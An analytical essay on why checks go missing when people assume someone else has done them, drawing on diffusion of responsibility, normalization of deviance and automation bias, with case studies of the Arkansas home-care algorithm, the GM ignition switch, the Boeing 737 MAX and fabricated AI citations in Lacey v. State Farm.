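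Suppose 10% of new systems have a serious fault, and the vendor approves 95% of sound systems and 50% of faulty ones. The vendor's approval lowers the chance of a fault to about 5.5%. If an officer then signs whatever the vendor approves, the chance stays at 5.5%. If the officer instead runs his own test, which passes 95% of the sound systems and 10% of the faulty ones, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.6%. A caseworker who sees both signatures can't tell whether the officer ran a test.

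The caseworker had even less to go on, since nobody had told her that anyone had tested the system. She inferred it from what agencies normally do and from having heard of no problems. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examines this second kind of inference in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). By his account, silence about something is good evidence against it only if some source would reliably find and report it, has had enough time to do so, and would have reached the person relying on the silence. In the first week after the launch, silence about errors in the benefit amounts is almost no evidence that the amounts are correct. After a year it is stronger evidence, but only if somebody is comparing the amounts with the law and would tell the caseworkers about a mismatch.

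The sociologist Ron Westrum (2016) gives an example of misleading silence in *Getting information flow*. In his account, British scientists in Antarctica found that the ozone layer was thinning, while an American satellite built to measure ozone seemed to show nothing unusual. The British team kept quiet about their data for three years because they didn't want to look stupid. The satellite was working properly, but a computer on the ground had removed the unusual readings.

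The engineer relied on a check that hadn't happened yet, so she couldn't have had evidence that it took place. A written test plan or a contract clause would have given her grounds to expect it, but she had neither.

How much evidence a person needs depends on what is at stake and how easily she can get it. In the earlier example, the chance of a fault was 10% in an untested system and about 1.1% in one that had passed a proper test. A caseworker who is only 90% sure that the test took place should put the chance at about 2%, nearly twice as high as if she were certain. To deal with her doubt, she could ask to see the test log rather than recalculate every payment.

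A defender of reliance could answer that she would then be trusting the log. Hardwig similarly says that using one expert to assess another only extends and refines our dependence. But a log that sets the program's figures beside hand calculations for a hundred old cases is much better evidence than a signature, because it is harder to produce without doing the work. By this standard, the officer has the weakest excuse of the three, since testing was his assigned duty and he had someone to ask.

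### Many hands and unassigned work

Even if the fault lies in the arrangement, somebody may still be responsible for the arrangement. Among public officials, that person is hard to find because officials share decisions. Thompson (1980) named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*.

The problem mainly concerns blame, but Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, adds that people who share responsibility for a harm are less likely to recognize their responsibility. This is close to premise 2, though he offers it as a general observation and doesn't test it.

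Thompson also limits the excuse of ignorance. Some faults are so common in organizations that a competent official should expect them and take precautions, even if he couldn't have predicted the particular mistake. The procurement officer had no reason to foresee that the program would multiply weekly wages by five, but he should have known that vendors sometimes test less than their customers assume.

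Looking for the people who designed a bad arrangement often leads back to the same problem, because those who knew about the defect may not have been the ones with the power to fix it. Thompson therefore wants organizations to name overseers who must monitor the arrangement from then on and answer for it if it fails. He admits the irony of adding more people to solve the problem of many hands. An overseer's approval could also make everyone else less careful, as happened in the checking experiments when people could see that someone reliable had gone before them.

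Sometimes a check is missing because nobody ever had the job of doing it. Westrum describes a near-miss between American helicopters and fighter jets in Iraq in 1992. The near-miss came up one night in a bar that the Army and the Air Force shared, but nobody there reported it, and Westrum asks who was supposed to. In 1994, American fighters shot down two Black Hawk helicopters in northern Iraq, killing 26 people.

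Westrum's account is consistent with diffusion, since everyone in the bar knew that the others had heard the story too. If diffusion was the cause, someone who had heard it alone would have been more likely to report it. But the account is also consistent with nobody having the duty to pass on such stories and nobody knowing whom to call. In that case, someone who had heard it alone might not have reported it either.

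Official inquiries can make it harder to distinguish diffusion of responsibility from other explanations. Thompson criticizes the commission on the September 11 attacks for phrases such as "information was not shared", which leave out who failed to share it. Without that name, readers can't tell whether the person had a duty to share the information, lacked the time, or expected a colleague to do it.

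### O-rings and foam

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, because rubber-like seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of a booster rocket. O-rings had come back damaged from earlier flights for years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the accident thinking that NASA's managers had knowingly broken safety rules. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) recounts how she changed her mind after reading the agency's documents. Actions that looked like violations after the accident had followed NASA's procedures at the time.

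Vaughan calls the process she found "the normalization of deviance." When engineers found unexpected damage after a flight, they treated it as a possible danger, analyzed it, sometimes made a repair, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* mentions one such repair, a heat-resistant putty used as an extra seal. When the next flight returned safely, the decision seemed right. The damage the engineers had accepted became the standard for judging later damage, so they gradually accepted more.

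The warnings were also hard to interpret. Some were mixed, because several flights without damage followed one with damage. Others were weak, because the damage seemed to come from conditions that were unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, the warnings became routine, and people took them as a sign that the machine was behaving as expected.

The engineers who accepted the damage had investigated it themselves, repeatedly, and reached the wrong conclusion. They had not assumed that somebody else had looked into it, so diffusion of responsibility explains little here. A benefits office could make the same kind of mistake if caseworkers investigated the first few complaints from weekly-paid claimants, put them down to months with five paydays, and then used that explanation for every later complaint.

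Vaughan uses a different idea, structural secrecy, to explain why nobody outside the project stepped in. Everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring damage, but the people responsible for oversight depended on the project's engineers to tell them how serious it was. Before each launch, the engineers' risk assessments went through four levels of review. At the lowest level, people argued for whole days over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the charts had shrunk to two pages and the discussion to ten minutes, and the contradictory data had disappeared. Vaughan adds in *System Effects* that NASA's safety staff could not run independent tests that might have challenged the engineers' conclusions.

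A reviewer at the top may also have read less carefully because three other levels had already approved the launch. Vaughan's evidence shows what reached him more clearly than how carefully he read it. But his two pages left out the contradictory data, so a stronger sense of duty would have revealed it only if it had led him to ask for the rest.

NASA staff believed that following every rule meant they had done everything possible to make the flight safe. The procurement officer may feel the same about completing his acceptance form. People who see completing the procedure as doing the job can miss a check without leaving it to someone else.

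The shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003 after a piece of foam struck its left wing during launch. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) describes how worried engineers asked for satellite images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. Managers refused, having decided without adequate data that the tiles would only need repair after landing. Foam had struck the shuttle on every earlier mission. The engineers wanted to make the check, so diffusion of responsibility among them does not explain its absence.

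Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest against launching Challenger, criticized Vaughan's explanation. After reading her manuscript, he told her, "You make us sound like puppets." Normalization is also easy to find in hindsight, since almost any fault that lasts for years will have produced warnings that people explained away. Still, her work shows the risk of relying on inquiries. Fifteen working engineers took part in the discussion on the night before the launch, but the official commission called only the seven who had opposed launching to testify, so the testimony gave a poor idea of what the other eight believed.

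### Fear, overwork and lack of skill

A person can know that something is wrong and still do nothing. One NASA engineer told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but that he was "not of that grade structure or anything". He may have feared the consequences of objecting, or thought that nobody would listen to someone of his rank. Either way, he already had doubts, so telling him that nobody else had dealt with the problem might not have helped. Employees can stay silent about shared problems for the same reasons, so Hussain and colleagues controlled for them.

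Fear can stop people from checking for errors as well as from reporting them. If the caseworker recalculates the cleaner's benefit and finds an error, she must either tell her manager or live with having said nothing. She can avoid that choice by not recalculating it.

Westrum gives a military example of someone who did object. Jack Broughton commanded a squadron of F-106 fighters, whose ejection seat had killed 13 pilots. He told a three-star general that he would not fly the planes unless the general took personal responsibility for the next death. The general gave in, and the Air Force changed the seat. Broughton risked his job, which most people who notice a fault are unwilling to do.

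Others would check if they had the time. A manager on NASA's booster project told Vaughan that, as launches became more frequent, "we were just getting buried under all this stuff". Another spent far more of each day on parachutes than on O-rings because the parachute problem was costing money. If a parachute failed, an expensive booster sank, whereas a damaged O-ring had no serious economic consequences.

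One person's lack of time can give another person a false reason for trust. Westrum cites a field study of the US Army in which commanders had to provide more training than the available hours allowed. They chose some of it to do and lied about the rest. An officer who reads the training records then has apparent grounds to believe the soldiers are ready. He is reasonably relying on people who were too busy, and none of them need have felt less responsible because of anyone else.

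A check can also be missing because people lack the skill or access to do it, especially when more than one firm is involved. Brown points out that a small company selling an AI product may not have the "power, access or capability" to deal with every risk it poses. The company may need information that only its supplier has, and a way to get the supplier to fix faults.

### Trusting the computer

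*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. This can lead to an error of omission, when a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. The caseworker makes this error if she never looks at the cleaner's payslips because the program has not flagged the case. Automation bias can also lead to an error of commission, when a person follows the system's wrong advice. The caseworker makes this error if she works out the right amount by hand but sends the letter with the program's figure anyway.

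Automation bias can occur when no one else is involved. Kahn and colleagues quote an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who had been testing the company's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, in 2016. He had become so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Diffusion of responsibility is an unlikely explanation, because he had no colleague to leave the driving to.

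Automation bias is harder to separate from reasonable reliance, since trusting an accurate machine is sensible. When a person who relies reasonably on a system learns that it has a fault, or that nobody has tested it, she becomes more careful, while a person with automation bias may go on preferring its answer. She may also carry trust over from a good system to a worse one. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who had first used a more capable automated system tended to bring that trust to other systems.

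Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to the user's experience, the design of the system and the organization's rules. For example, an agency might require caseworkers to write a justification when they change the program's figure, but not when they accept it. A caseworker who then accepts nearly every figure may have no particular faith in computers, but be short of time or afraid of having to defend herself.

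### From the laboratory to the organization

Most of the direct evidence for diffusion comes from people with no special role who were dealing with strangers. Organizations differ from these settings in at least six ways, and the differences don't all support the same conclusion.

People are less prone to diffusion of responsibility when a duty is assigned to them. Someone whose job is to test the wage rule has less reason to think that everyone is equally responsible for testing it. Her colleagues, however, can rely on her and may do less than if nobody had the job.

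Specialization weakens diffusion of responsibility only in the specialist, and it strengthens her colleagues' reliance on her. The only lawyer on a project can't assume that the engineers will check her reading of the law, and people loaf less when they can contribute something their partners can't. But the engineers have a good reason to leave the law to her.

Working in sequence should make people more inclined to hold back, mainly those near the end, as the experiments in which people checked one after another suggested.

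A contract between firms can strengthen diffusion of responsibility if each side can read it as putting the duty to check on the other. A clause that specifies who must test what, and lets the buyer see the results, should weaken that diffusion. Contracts can also prevent checks outright, for instance when a vendor treats its performance data as proprietary. Even a buyer who feels responsible for checking then lacks access to the data.

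Working together repeatedly weakens diffusion of responsibility when colleagues learn who did the work and who didn't. It also builds a record of success, which gives people a reason to trust one another and check less. Checking less is sensible if the record covers what the check would test. The officer can infer very little about whether the amounts are correct from ten years without a software crash.

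Finally, people in organizations may not know of one another, while participants in the experiments usually knew how many others there were. An engineer who has never considered that anyone else could check the wage rule can't be diffusing responsibility to them. If she vaguely believes that "someone at the agency" will check it, the effect could be stronger than in the laboratory, because she can't see that person fail to act. No experiment described so far has compared a vague belief with knowledge of a particular partner.

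On balance, these differences make reasonable reliance more likely in organizations than in the laboratory, but they don't show whether diffusion is stronger or weaker in organizations.

### Telling the explanations apart

An agency could distinguish between some of these explanations by changing one thing at a time and recording how much each caseworker checks. It could reduce the number of people able to check, name one of them to do it, hide the results of earlier checks, or give each person feedback on the errors they found and missed. It could also tell the whole office that nobody has compared the payments with the law. The table shows the change in each person's checking that each explanation predicts.

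| Explanation | Fewer possible checkers | One named person | Earlier results hidden | Individual feedback | Missing information supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | More | More from her, less from others | Little change | More | Little change, as others could still act |
| Reasonable reliance | More, if a trusted checker leaves | Little change | More | More, if it reveals missed errors | More |
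| Unassigned duty | Little change | Much more from her | Little change | Little change until someone has the task | Little change |
| Structural secrecy | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change | More |
| Normalization of deviance | Little change | Little change | More, if she judges the original data afresh | Little change under the same standard | Little change |
| Fear or futility | Little change, or less | More, if the role protects her | Little change | Little change, or less | Little change |
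| Lack of time or skill | Less, as each has more to do | More, if time or training comes with it | Little change, or less | More, if it teaches the skill | More, if it makes the check easier |
| Automation bias | Little change | Little change | More, if the software's figure is also hidden | More, if it shows the software's errors | Less change than the facts justify |

These predictions follow from the definitions, and experiments have tested only a few of them. In the chemical plant experiments with people working in turn, the second person worked less hard only when she could see a partner's reliable results. That fits reasonable reliance better than diffusion, since the partner was there in both conditions. The results on individual feedback fit diffusion better. Partners who merely expected such feedback worked as hard as people alone, although expecting it gave them no information about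 whether their partner had missed anything. Both processes may well occur, even in the same person.

Naming one reviewer at Meta made reviews faster. This could be because it reduced diffusion of responsibility or because it assigned a duty that nobody had. Meta could distinguish these explanations by making teams smaller without naming a reviewer. If diffusion is the cause, each member of a team of three should respond sooner than each member of a team of ten. If the cause is that nobody has been assigned the review, the smaller team should be just as slow as the larger one.

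Giving caseworkers the missing information would be a good first experiment for the benefits agency, because it is easy and the agency ought to tell its staff the truth anyway. If they start checking payments, they were probably relying on a test that never took place, or did not know facts that would have worried them. If they don't, the agency could name one caseworker in each of several randomly chosen offices and give her time to check. A named caseworker who still does nothing may be afraid of the result, or may trust the program more than her own arithmetic. The agency could distinguish between these explanations by letting her report errors anonymously, or by asking her to calculate the benefit before she sees the program's figure.

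Even the first test could mislead, because staff who hear that nobody has tested the payments also learn that management cares about the payments. A caseworker who had been afraid to raise the matter might take the announcement as permission. The agency could allow for this by sending some offices an equally serious message that invites them to report errors but doesn't mention the missing test. It would give those offices the full facts soon afterwards.

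## Four technology failures examined

Experiments like these can't explain a failure that has already happened, so an investigator has to rely on what people wrote at the time and what they say now.

The claim "I thought someone else had checked" nearly always comes after a failure, from people with a motive to make it. Emails, minutes and test records from before the failure are better evidence, but they have gaps. Someone who takes a check for granted has no reason to mention it, and some organizations discourage people from writing things down. General Motors staff were nervous about putting safety concerns on paper, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*.

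People's actions often help distinguish between explanations when their testimony does not. For example, it helps to know that someone checked some items carefully and skipped others, or learned that a check had failed and still did nothing.

Some records of this kind exist for the four cases, but much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in how the events are described. They include a plaintiffs' lawyer in Arkansas, an investigator General Motors hired, the majority staff of a congressional committee, and lawyers facing sanctions.

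### Arkansas's algorithm for home-care hours

Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, pays for carers to visit disabled and elderly people at home. In Arkansas, a nurse used to assess each person and decide how many hours of care they needed. From January 2016, the nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but a computer program set the hours. It used about 60 of the answers to sort people into 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) reports that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, though her condition hadn't improved.

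Four parties could have tested the program. InterRAI, a nonprofit group of health researchers led by Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, designed the algorithm. The Center for Information Management, a vendor, turned it into software for Arkansas. The state's Department of Human Services decided how many hours each group would get, and its nurses entered the answers.

The vendor had made two mistakes. It used a version of the algorithm that ignored problems related to diabetes, and it coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Fries later reported that leaving out diabetes had hurt about 19% of beneficiaries, or roughly 1,500 of the 8,000 people on the program. He didn't call this an error, because New York uses the same version, but he thought the other version suited Arkansas slightly better.

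The first sign of a problem came during a federal trial in 2016, when Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, asked Fries whether he could work out one person's group from her assessment. Fries did this for Ethel Jacobs, one of the plaintiffs. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation for her. This kind of check had been missing, and it took Fries part of a court hearing. The vendor or the department could have asked him to do the same for a few dozen people before the launch.

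The records contain little sign that each party thought another had done this. Douglas Zimmer, the vendor's president, expressed confidence in his own company's work on diabetes, telling Lecher, "As far as we knew, we were doing it the right way." He called the cerebral palsy mistake "an error on our part". Fries thought that whoever put the algorithm into use should explain it to the people it affected. Widder and Nafus heard similar views from software engineers, but Fries was talking about explaining the algorithm, not testing it.

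The department's officials seem to have lacked the skill to check the algorithm. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a handout for people on the program, the head of the division that ran it and senior members of his staff testified that they didn't understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. De Liban told Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that the state had made no projections of how large the cuts would be. Since the officials knew of no colleague who could explain the algorithm, they can hardly have been counting on one to verify it. They may have trusted the vendor or Fries, which would explain why they didn't pay someone else to check it, but they may also never have thought of having it checked.

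Federal approval may have given officials some reassurance. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the federal Medicaid agency approved the program on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours. Approving a plan to use an algorithm would not reveal a coding error in the vendor's software, but an official could easily have mistaken the approval for a sign that the tool worked.

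The nurses were closest to the people who lost care. De Liban recalls them saying "It's not me; it's the computer." This was true, since the nurses no longer set the hours and didn't know how the algorithm worked, though it also sounds like displacement of responsibility. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that a federal official later told the state it could not let nurses use discretion in allocating hours. A nurse who felt fully responsible for Dobbs could have complained to her manager but could not have recalculated the hours.

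The department did look at some results, and in May 2016 it found that 47% of beneficiaries, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. It had expected changes because it thought the old assessments were open to favoritism, and a spokesperson told a local newspaper that the new ones were "much more objective". A large cut could therefore look like a correction of nurses' overgenerous assessments. This is closer to Vaughan's normalization of deviance than to diffusion of responsibility, because the officials had a ready explanation for evidence that should have worried them.

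An appeal could not expose the coding error unless somebody recalculated the hours, and the people appealing didn't know there was an error to look for. Of 196 people who appealed at one point before the federal ruling, only nine won, mostly on procedural grounds. An official might also have taken the other 187 defeats as evidence that the program was accurate.

The emails that officials wrote after learning of the cerebral palsy error are more revealing than their testimony. Some officials suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to contest the cuts. Another replied that compensating people for care they had needed and not received "feels like the right thing to do". In the emails that Lecher quotes, no official expresses surprise that somebody else had failed to test the software, but these emails are about compensation, so the subject may not have come up.

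### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2014, General Motors (GM) recalled about 2.6 million Chevrolet Cobalts and other small cars. The ignition key could slip out of position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and disabled the air bags. Engineers had known about the stalls for about ten years. GM hired a former federal prosecutor to find out why the recall had taken so long, and he delivered his *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* that May (Valukas, 2014). His team held more than 350 interviews and reviewed 41 million documents (Los Angeles Times, *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*).

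Valukas concluded that "although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility", which could serve as a definition of diffusion. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes this conclusion and his complaint that the switch passed through an astonishing number of committees without any identifiable decision-maker. A witness described the "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed outwards at others. GM Authority (2014) quotes Valukas's explanation of the gesture as "the sense that someone else is responsible".

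However, GM was missing both a check and a repair, and the salute explains one much better than the other.

GM failed to check what else stopped working when the key slipped. The engineers who investigated the stalls didn't understand that the air bags would not inflate, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). GM had a committee for catching this kind of connection, the Vehicle and Process Integration Review. Valukas explains that it brought together engineers who worked on different parts of the car to recognize when a problem in one part affected another.

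Ignorance is enough to explain the missing check, because an engineer who has never connected the key with the air bags has no reason to wonder whether a colleague has looked into it. Premise 1 requires a belief about other people's checks. An engineer who took the stalls to that committee might reasonably have thought that somebody in the room would mention the air bags if they mattered, but nothing Valukas quotes from the interviews suggests that anyone did think this.

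The failure to repair the cars is different, because people knew that they stalled. In November 2004, engineers took possible solutions to two committees, but no repair followed. Valukas also described the "GM nod", in which everybody at a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing. The first time this happens, each person may believe that one of the others will carry out the plan. After several such meetings, they must know that nobody will, and those who keep nodding have learned that doing nothing is safe for them.

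The salute is also ambiguous. A person who points at a colleague may be diffusing responsibility, stating correctly that the job belongs to someone else, or avoiding blame. We can't tell from one witness's description of the gesture which was most common.

Because GM didn't class the stalls as a safety problem, it would fix the switch only if the repair was worth the price. Valukas concluded that cost would have been irrelevant if GM had classified the problem correctly. A single engineer in charge of the switch could have rejected the repair as too expensive on her own if she had believed, like her colleagues, that a stall was only a nuisance. But one person who had followed the switch for years and read each crash report as it came in might have noticed the air bag problem sooner than a series of committees did.

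Missing information also delayed the investigation. In 2006, GM began using a switch with a longer plunger, which was harder to knock out of position. The engineers who later investigated the crashes never compared the two switches. According to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*, an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer did. If nobody had told GM's engineers about the change, they had little reason to compare parts they thought were the same.

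The Center for Auto Safety, which campaigns for safer cars, disputes Valukas's account. Its *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014) calls his findings "what amounts to a corporate defense against criminal charges". The group argues that he left out material showing that GM's top managers did regard stalling as a safety defect. Its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* adds that he interviewed nobody about the 2001 decision to use the switch with the short plunger.

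If the group is right, some managers knew about the problem and were not waiting for a colleague to act. A company may prefer an inquiry to find that nobody made the decision than that a particular person did. Valukas told the Senate that GM had given his firm unrestricted access to witnesses and documents, and his findings criticized the company. But GM chose and paid him, so the conclusion that "nobody took responsibility" needs the same caution as an employee's claim that "I assumed someone else had checked".

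### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Another crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both accidents, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the plane's larger engines changed how it handled. During development, Boeing expanded MCAS to work at lower speeds and let it move the tail much further. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single bad reading could activate it.

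The main American inquiry was the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, using an estimated 600,000 pages of records, two dozen official interviews and information from whistleblowers.

One of Boeing's own test pilots tried a scenario in which a ten-second response to MCAS would be catastrophic. He didn't leave the matter to others, but the dangerous result still didn't lead to a safe design. AirInsight (2020) summarizes the committee's wider finding that Boeing dismissed or inadequately addressed its own staff's concerns about MCAS. More careful checking by everyone at Boeing would not have helped much if managers ignored the results.

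The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to certify the plane, delegates some of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* lists this delegation among the committee's main criticisms, along with Boeing's withholding of crucial information about MCAS from the FAA, airlines and pilots. An FAA engineer who didn't know how powerful MCAS had become would have had no particular reason to examine it, even if she felt solely responsible for the plane's safety.

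Concealment and delegation made each other worse, because the FAA depended on Boeing for information and some of the people who might have noticed a gap in that information worked for Boeing. Delegation could also have caused diffusion of responsibility, if FAA engineers looked less carefully at work that Boeing's staff were checking too. Showing this would require comparing how closely the engineers examined delegated and undelegated work when they had the same information about both. Without that comparison, withheld information explains more of what the FAA missed.

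There is better evidence that people inside Boeing relied on one another. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the project's chief engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. His approval therefore added little evidence that MCAS was safe, like the signature of an officer who approves whatever the vendor does, though approving without full understanding may be unavoidable with something as complex as an airliner.

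Boeing also assumed that if MCAS malfunctioned, pilots who had never heard of it would recognize and correct the problem, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). This assumption was part of the reasoning behind the design, not an excuse made after the crashes. It resembles the benefits engineer's belief that the agency would test her software later, except that Boeing expected pilots to rescue the plane, not inspect it beforehand.

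Boeing made its own assumption less likely to be true. It rejected an indicator light for MCAS, and references to the system were removed from pilots' documents.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested afterwards that the certification had complied with the regulations. That may be correct, and NASA's staff had followed their procedures too. A belief that others had checked cannot explain why the planes kept flying for more than four months after the first crash, because by then the FAA was analyzing the risk itself.

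### Lacey v. State Farm

The last case is much smaller but unusually well documented. In April 2025, lawyers at Ellis George and K&L Gates, who represented Jackie Lacey in her suit against the insurer State Farm, filed a ten-page brief in which about nine of the 27 legal citations were wrong. At least two of the cited cases didn't exist, and several quotations were invented. An AI program had produced the fake cases and quotations. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence, described what happened in an order and attached the lawyers' sworn statements (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025)).

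Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for another trial. He used three AI tools to help write an outline for the brief and emailed it to K&L Gates on April 9 without mentioning the AI. Keian Vahedy, an associate at K&L Gates, wrote the first draft from the outline. Ryan Keech, a partner there, commented on the draft but didn't check the citations. On April 13, Copeland approved the revisions and said that his firm would finalize and file the brief, which it did the next day.

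According to their statements, all three relied on somebody else:

- Copeland wrote that a thorough citation check should have taken place, "which I assumed had been completed". His firm added that he had expected the people drafting the brief to do it.
- Vahedy believed that the sources in the outline were "true, accurate, and already cite checked".
- Keech didn't doubt the outline, and he "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that Copeland's firm would check the citations before filing.

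The pattern is almost the same as in the hypothetical case about benefits. Copeland corresponds to the engineer, Keech to the procurement officer and Vahedy to the caseworker.

The lawyers wrote these statements when Wilner was already considering sanctions. They had strong reason to present the errors as an honest misunderstanding rather than carelessness, and their firms' joint submission called the errors inadvertent. Wilner had no reason to doubt their sworn accounts, but he still found that the lawyers had collectively acted in a way "tantamount to bad faith". The statements also contain admissions that hurt the people making them. Copeland wrote that the problem "began with me—full stop", and that he had known of the California bar's guidance on AI and of his duty to double-check sources.

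Vahedy's conduct is stronger evidence than anyone's account of their beliefs. He says he used Westlaw, a legal database, to verify the cases he found himself, but not those in Copeland's outline. He therefore had the time, skill and access to check citations, and he regarded checking as part of his job, at least for his own research. The difference was where the citations came from. He had once worked at Ellis George and thought highly of its standards, so he appears to have relied on a trusted colleague. Like the second inspectors in the experiments with visible results, he saw finished work from somebody he thought reliable.

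This comparison depends on Vahedy's account, though it fits the result. Wilner traced the bad research to the outline, and Copeland agreed that K&L Gates had added most of the brief's citations.

Vahedy relied on Copeland with good evidence that Copeland was usually careful, but none that he had checked these particular citations. Copeland's firm says he had described his notes as "not intended to be a guide". A check would also have taken little effort. If nine of the 27 citations were wrong, a random sample of five would have had an 89% chance of including at least one bad one. Wilner found the problem simply because he wanted to read the cases.

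Missing information also contributed. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using such AI tools without training, and neither Keech nor Vahedy knew that Copeland had used any. If they had known, they might have checked his citations. Copeland himself knew about the AI, so missing information can't explain his failure. Lack of time and his expectation that the drafters would check explain it better.

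The firms had also not assigned anyone to check the citations. K&L Gates correctly pointed out that it had neither signed nor filed the brief, and Ellis George correctly pointed out that Copeland had not been primarily responsible for drafting it. Each firm could regard the checks as the other's job because nobody had said whether they were part of drafting or filing.

The most informative part of the case came after the first filing. At about 4 p.m. on April 14, Wilner emailed the lawyers that he couldn't find two of the citations. By Keech's account, this made it obvious that "whatever cite check had been performed had issues". If the lawyers had skipped the check only because they thought someone else had done it properly, they should now have checked the whole brief. Instead, they replaced the two citations and refiled about two hours later, with around six AI errors still in the text.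 Vahedy told Wilner that the two references had been "inadvertently included".

Keech explains that he thought the problem was limited to those two citations and probably came from technical difficulties with the filing. That is possible, but learning that a check had failed clearly did not lead to a better one.

The next day, Wilner ordered either Copeland or Keech to review every citation personally and swear to the result. Both of them checked the entire brief, and so did Vahedy, whom Wilner hadn't named. A group that diffuses responsibility might have left the work to one of the two named lawyers. The threat of sanctions may have mattered more than the naming, because it gave each lawyer a personal reason to check. Participants in the chemical plant experiments also stopped loafing when they expected feedback on their own work.

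Even these three checks were probably not independent. Copeland wrote that he had compared his findings with his colleagues'. All three statements list the same ten citations and give page 477 for a passage that Wilner had found on page 483.

Wilner struck the briefs, denied the request for evidence that the briefs supported, and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. He called the affair a "collective debacle" and imposed no penalty on any individual lawyer. In this case, at least, shared responsibility reduced the blame each person received.

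### How the cases divide

The records only partly support the explanations one might expect for these failures: that people in the Arkansas and Lacey cases relied on each other's checks, that colleagues at General Motors passed responsibility to one another, and that Boeing's regulator lacked information.

| Case | Who exposed the problem | Explanations that fit best | Evidence of a belief that others had checked or would |
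|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | The designer, when a plaintiffs' lawyer asked him to | Lack of skill, and cuts that officials expected | Very little |
| General Motors | A plaintiff's expert, who compared the switches | Ignorance about the air bags, and a repair that nobody owned | Indirect, and mostly about the repair |
| Boeing | Investigators, after two crashes | Withheld information, and test results that changed too little | Designers counted on pilots, and the chief engineer approved what he didn't fully understand |
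| Lacey | The special master, who looked up the cases | Reliance on trusted colleagues, and an unassigned duty | Strong, but mostly from sworn statements made afterwards |

Arkansas is the biggest surprise. Like the hypothetical benefits case, it involved a designer, a vendor, an agency and frontline staff, but there is little evidence that they were thinking about one another's checks. Boeing is a smaller surprise in the other direction, because its designers explicitly assumed they could rely on pilots.

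The explanations also fit individual people better than they fit whole cases. Copeland knew about the AI but was short of time, while Vahedy had time to check but didn't know about it. A Boeing engineer whose manager dismissed her concerns needed someone to listen, while an FAA engineer needed to be told about them. An inquiry that looks for a single cause of a failure will probably miss these differences.

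These cases also don't isolate diffusion of responsibility. The GM salute comes closest, but it mainly concerns a repair. Lacey supports premise 1 well and shows that a person can skip a check because of a belief about a colleague. But Vahedy seems to have thought the check was unnecessary, which falls under the part of premise 2 about the value of checking. He says he took accuracy seriously, and his handling of his own citations doesn't contradict that.

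### Cases chosen because they failed

All four cases were chosen because something went wrong, so they can't show how dangerous it is to assume that someone else has checked. People make the same assumption every day about systems and documents that turn out to be fine. Keech had worked with Copeland for years, and the two firms told Wilner that nothing like this had happened before in their lawyers' work. If Keech had trusted Copeland's citations the same way on earlier briefs, his trust had caused no known harm.

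A hypothetical example shows the difficulty. Suppose organizations launch 1,000 systems, and for 900 of them somebody wrongly assumes that a colleague has checked the system properly. Suppose also that 2% of systems fail whether or not anyone makes that assumption.

| | Systems | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody wrongly assumed a check | 900 | 18 |
| Nobody did | 100 | 2 |

An investigator who studied only the 20 failures would find the assumption in 18 of them, or 90%, and might conclude that it caused them. Suppose instead that the assumption doubles the risk, so that only one of the 100 systems without it fails. The investigator would then find it in 18 of 19 failures, or 95%. Four cases are too few to distinguish these possibilities. All four would contain the assumption about 66% of the time if it were harmless, and about 81% if it doubled the risk.

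Records of the four failures don't show how often systems fail when nobody assumes that someone else has checked them, or how often a proper check catches a fault before launch. A researcher would need both figures for comparison. When a vendor's engineer finds and corrects a coding error before launch, there is no lawsuit or hearing to document it.

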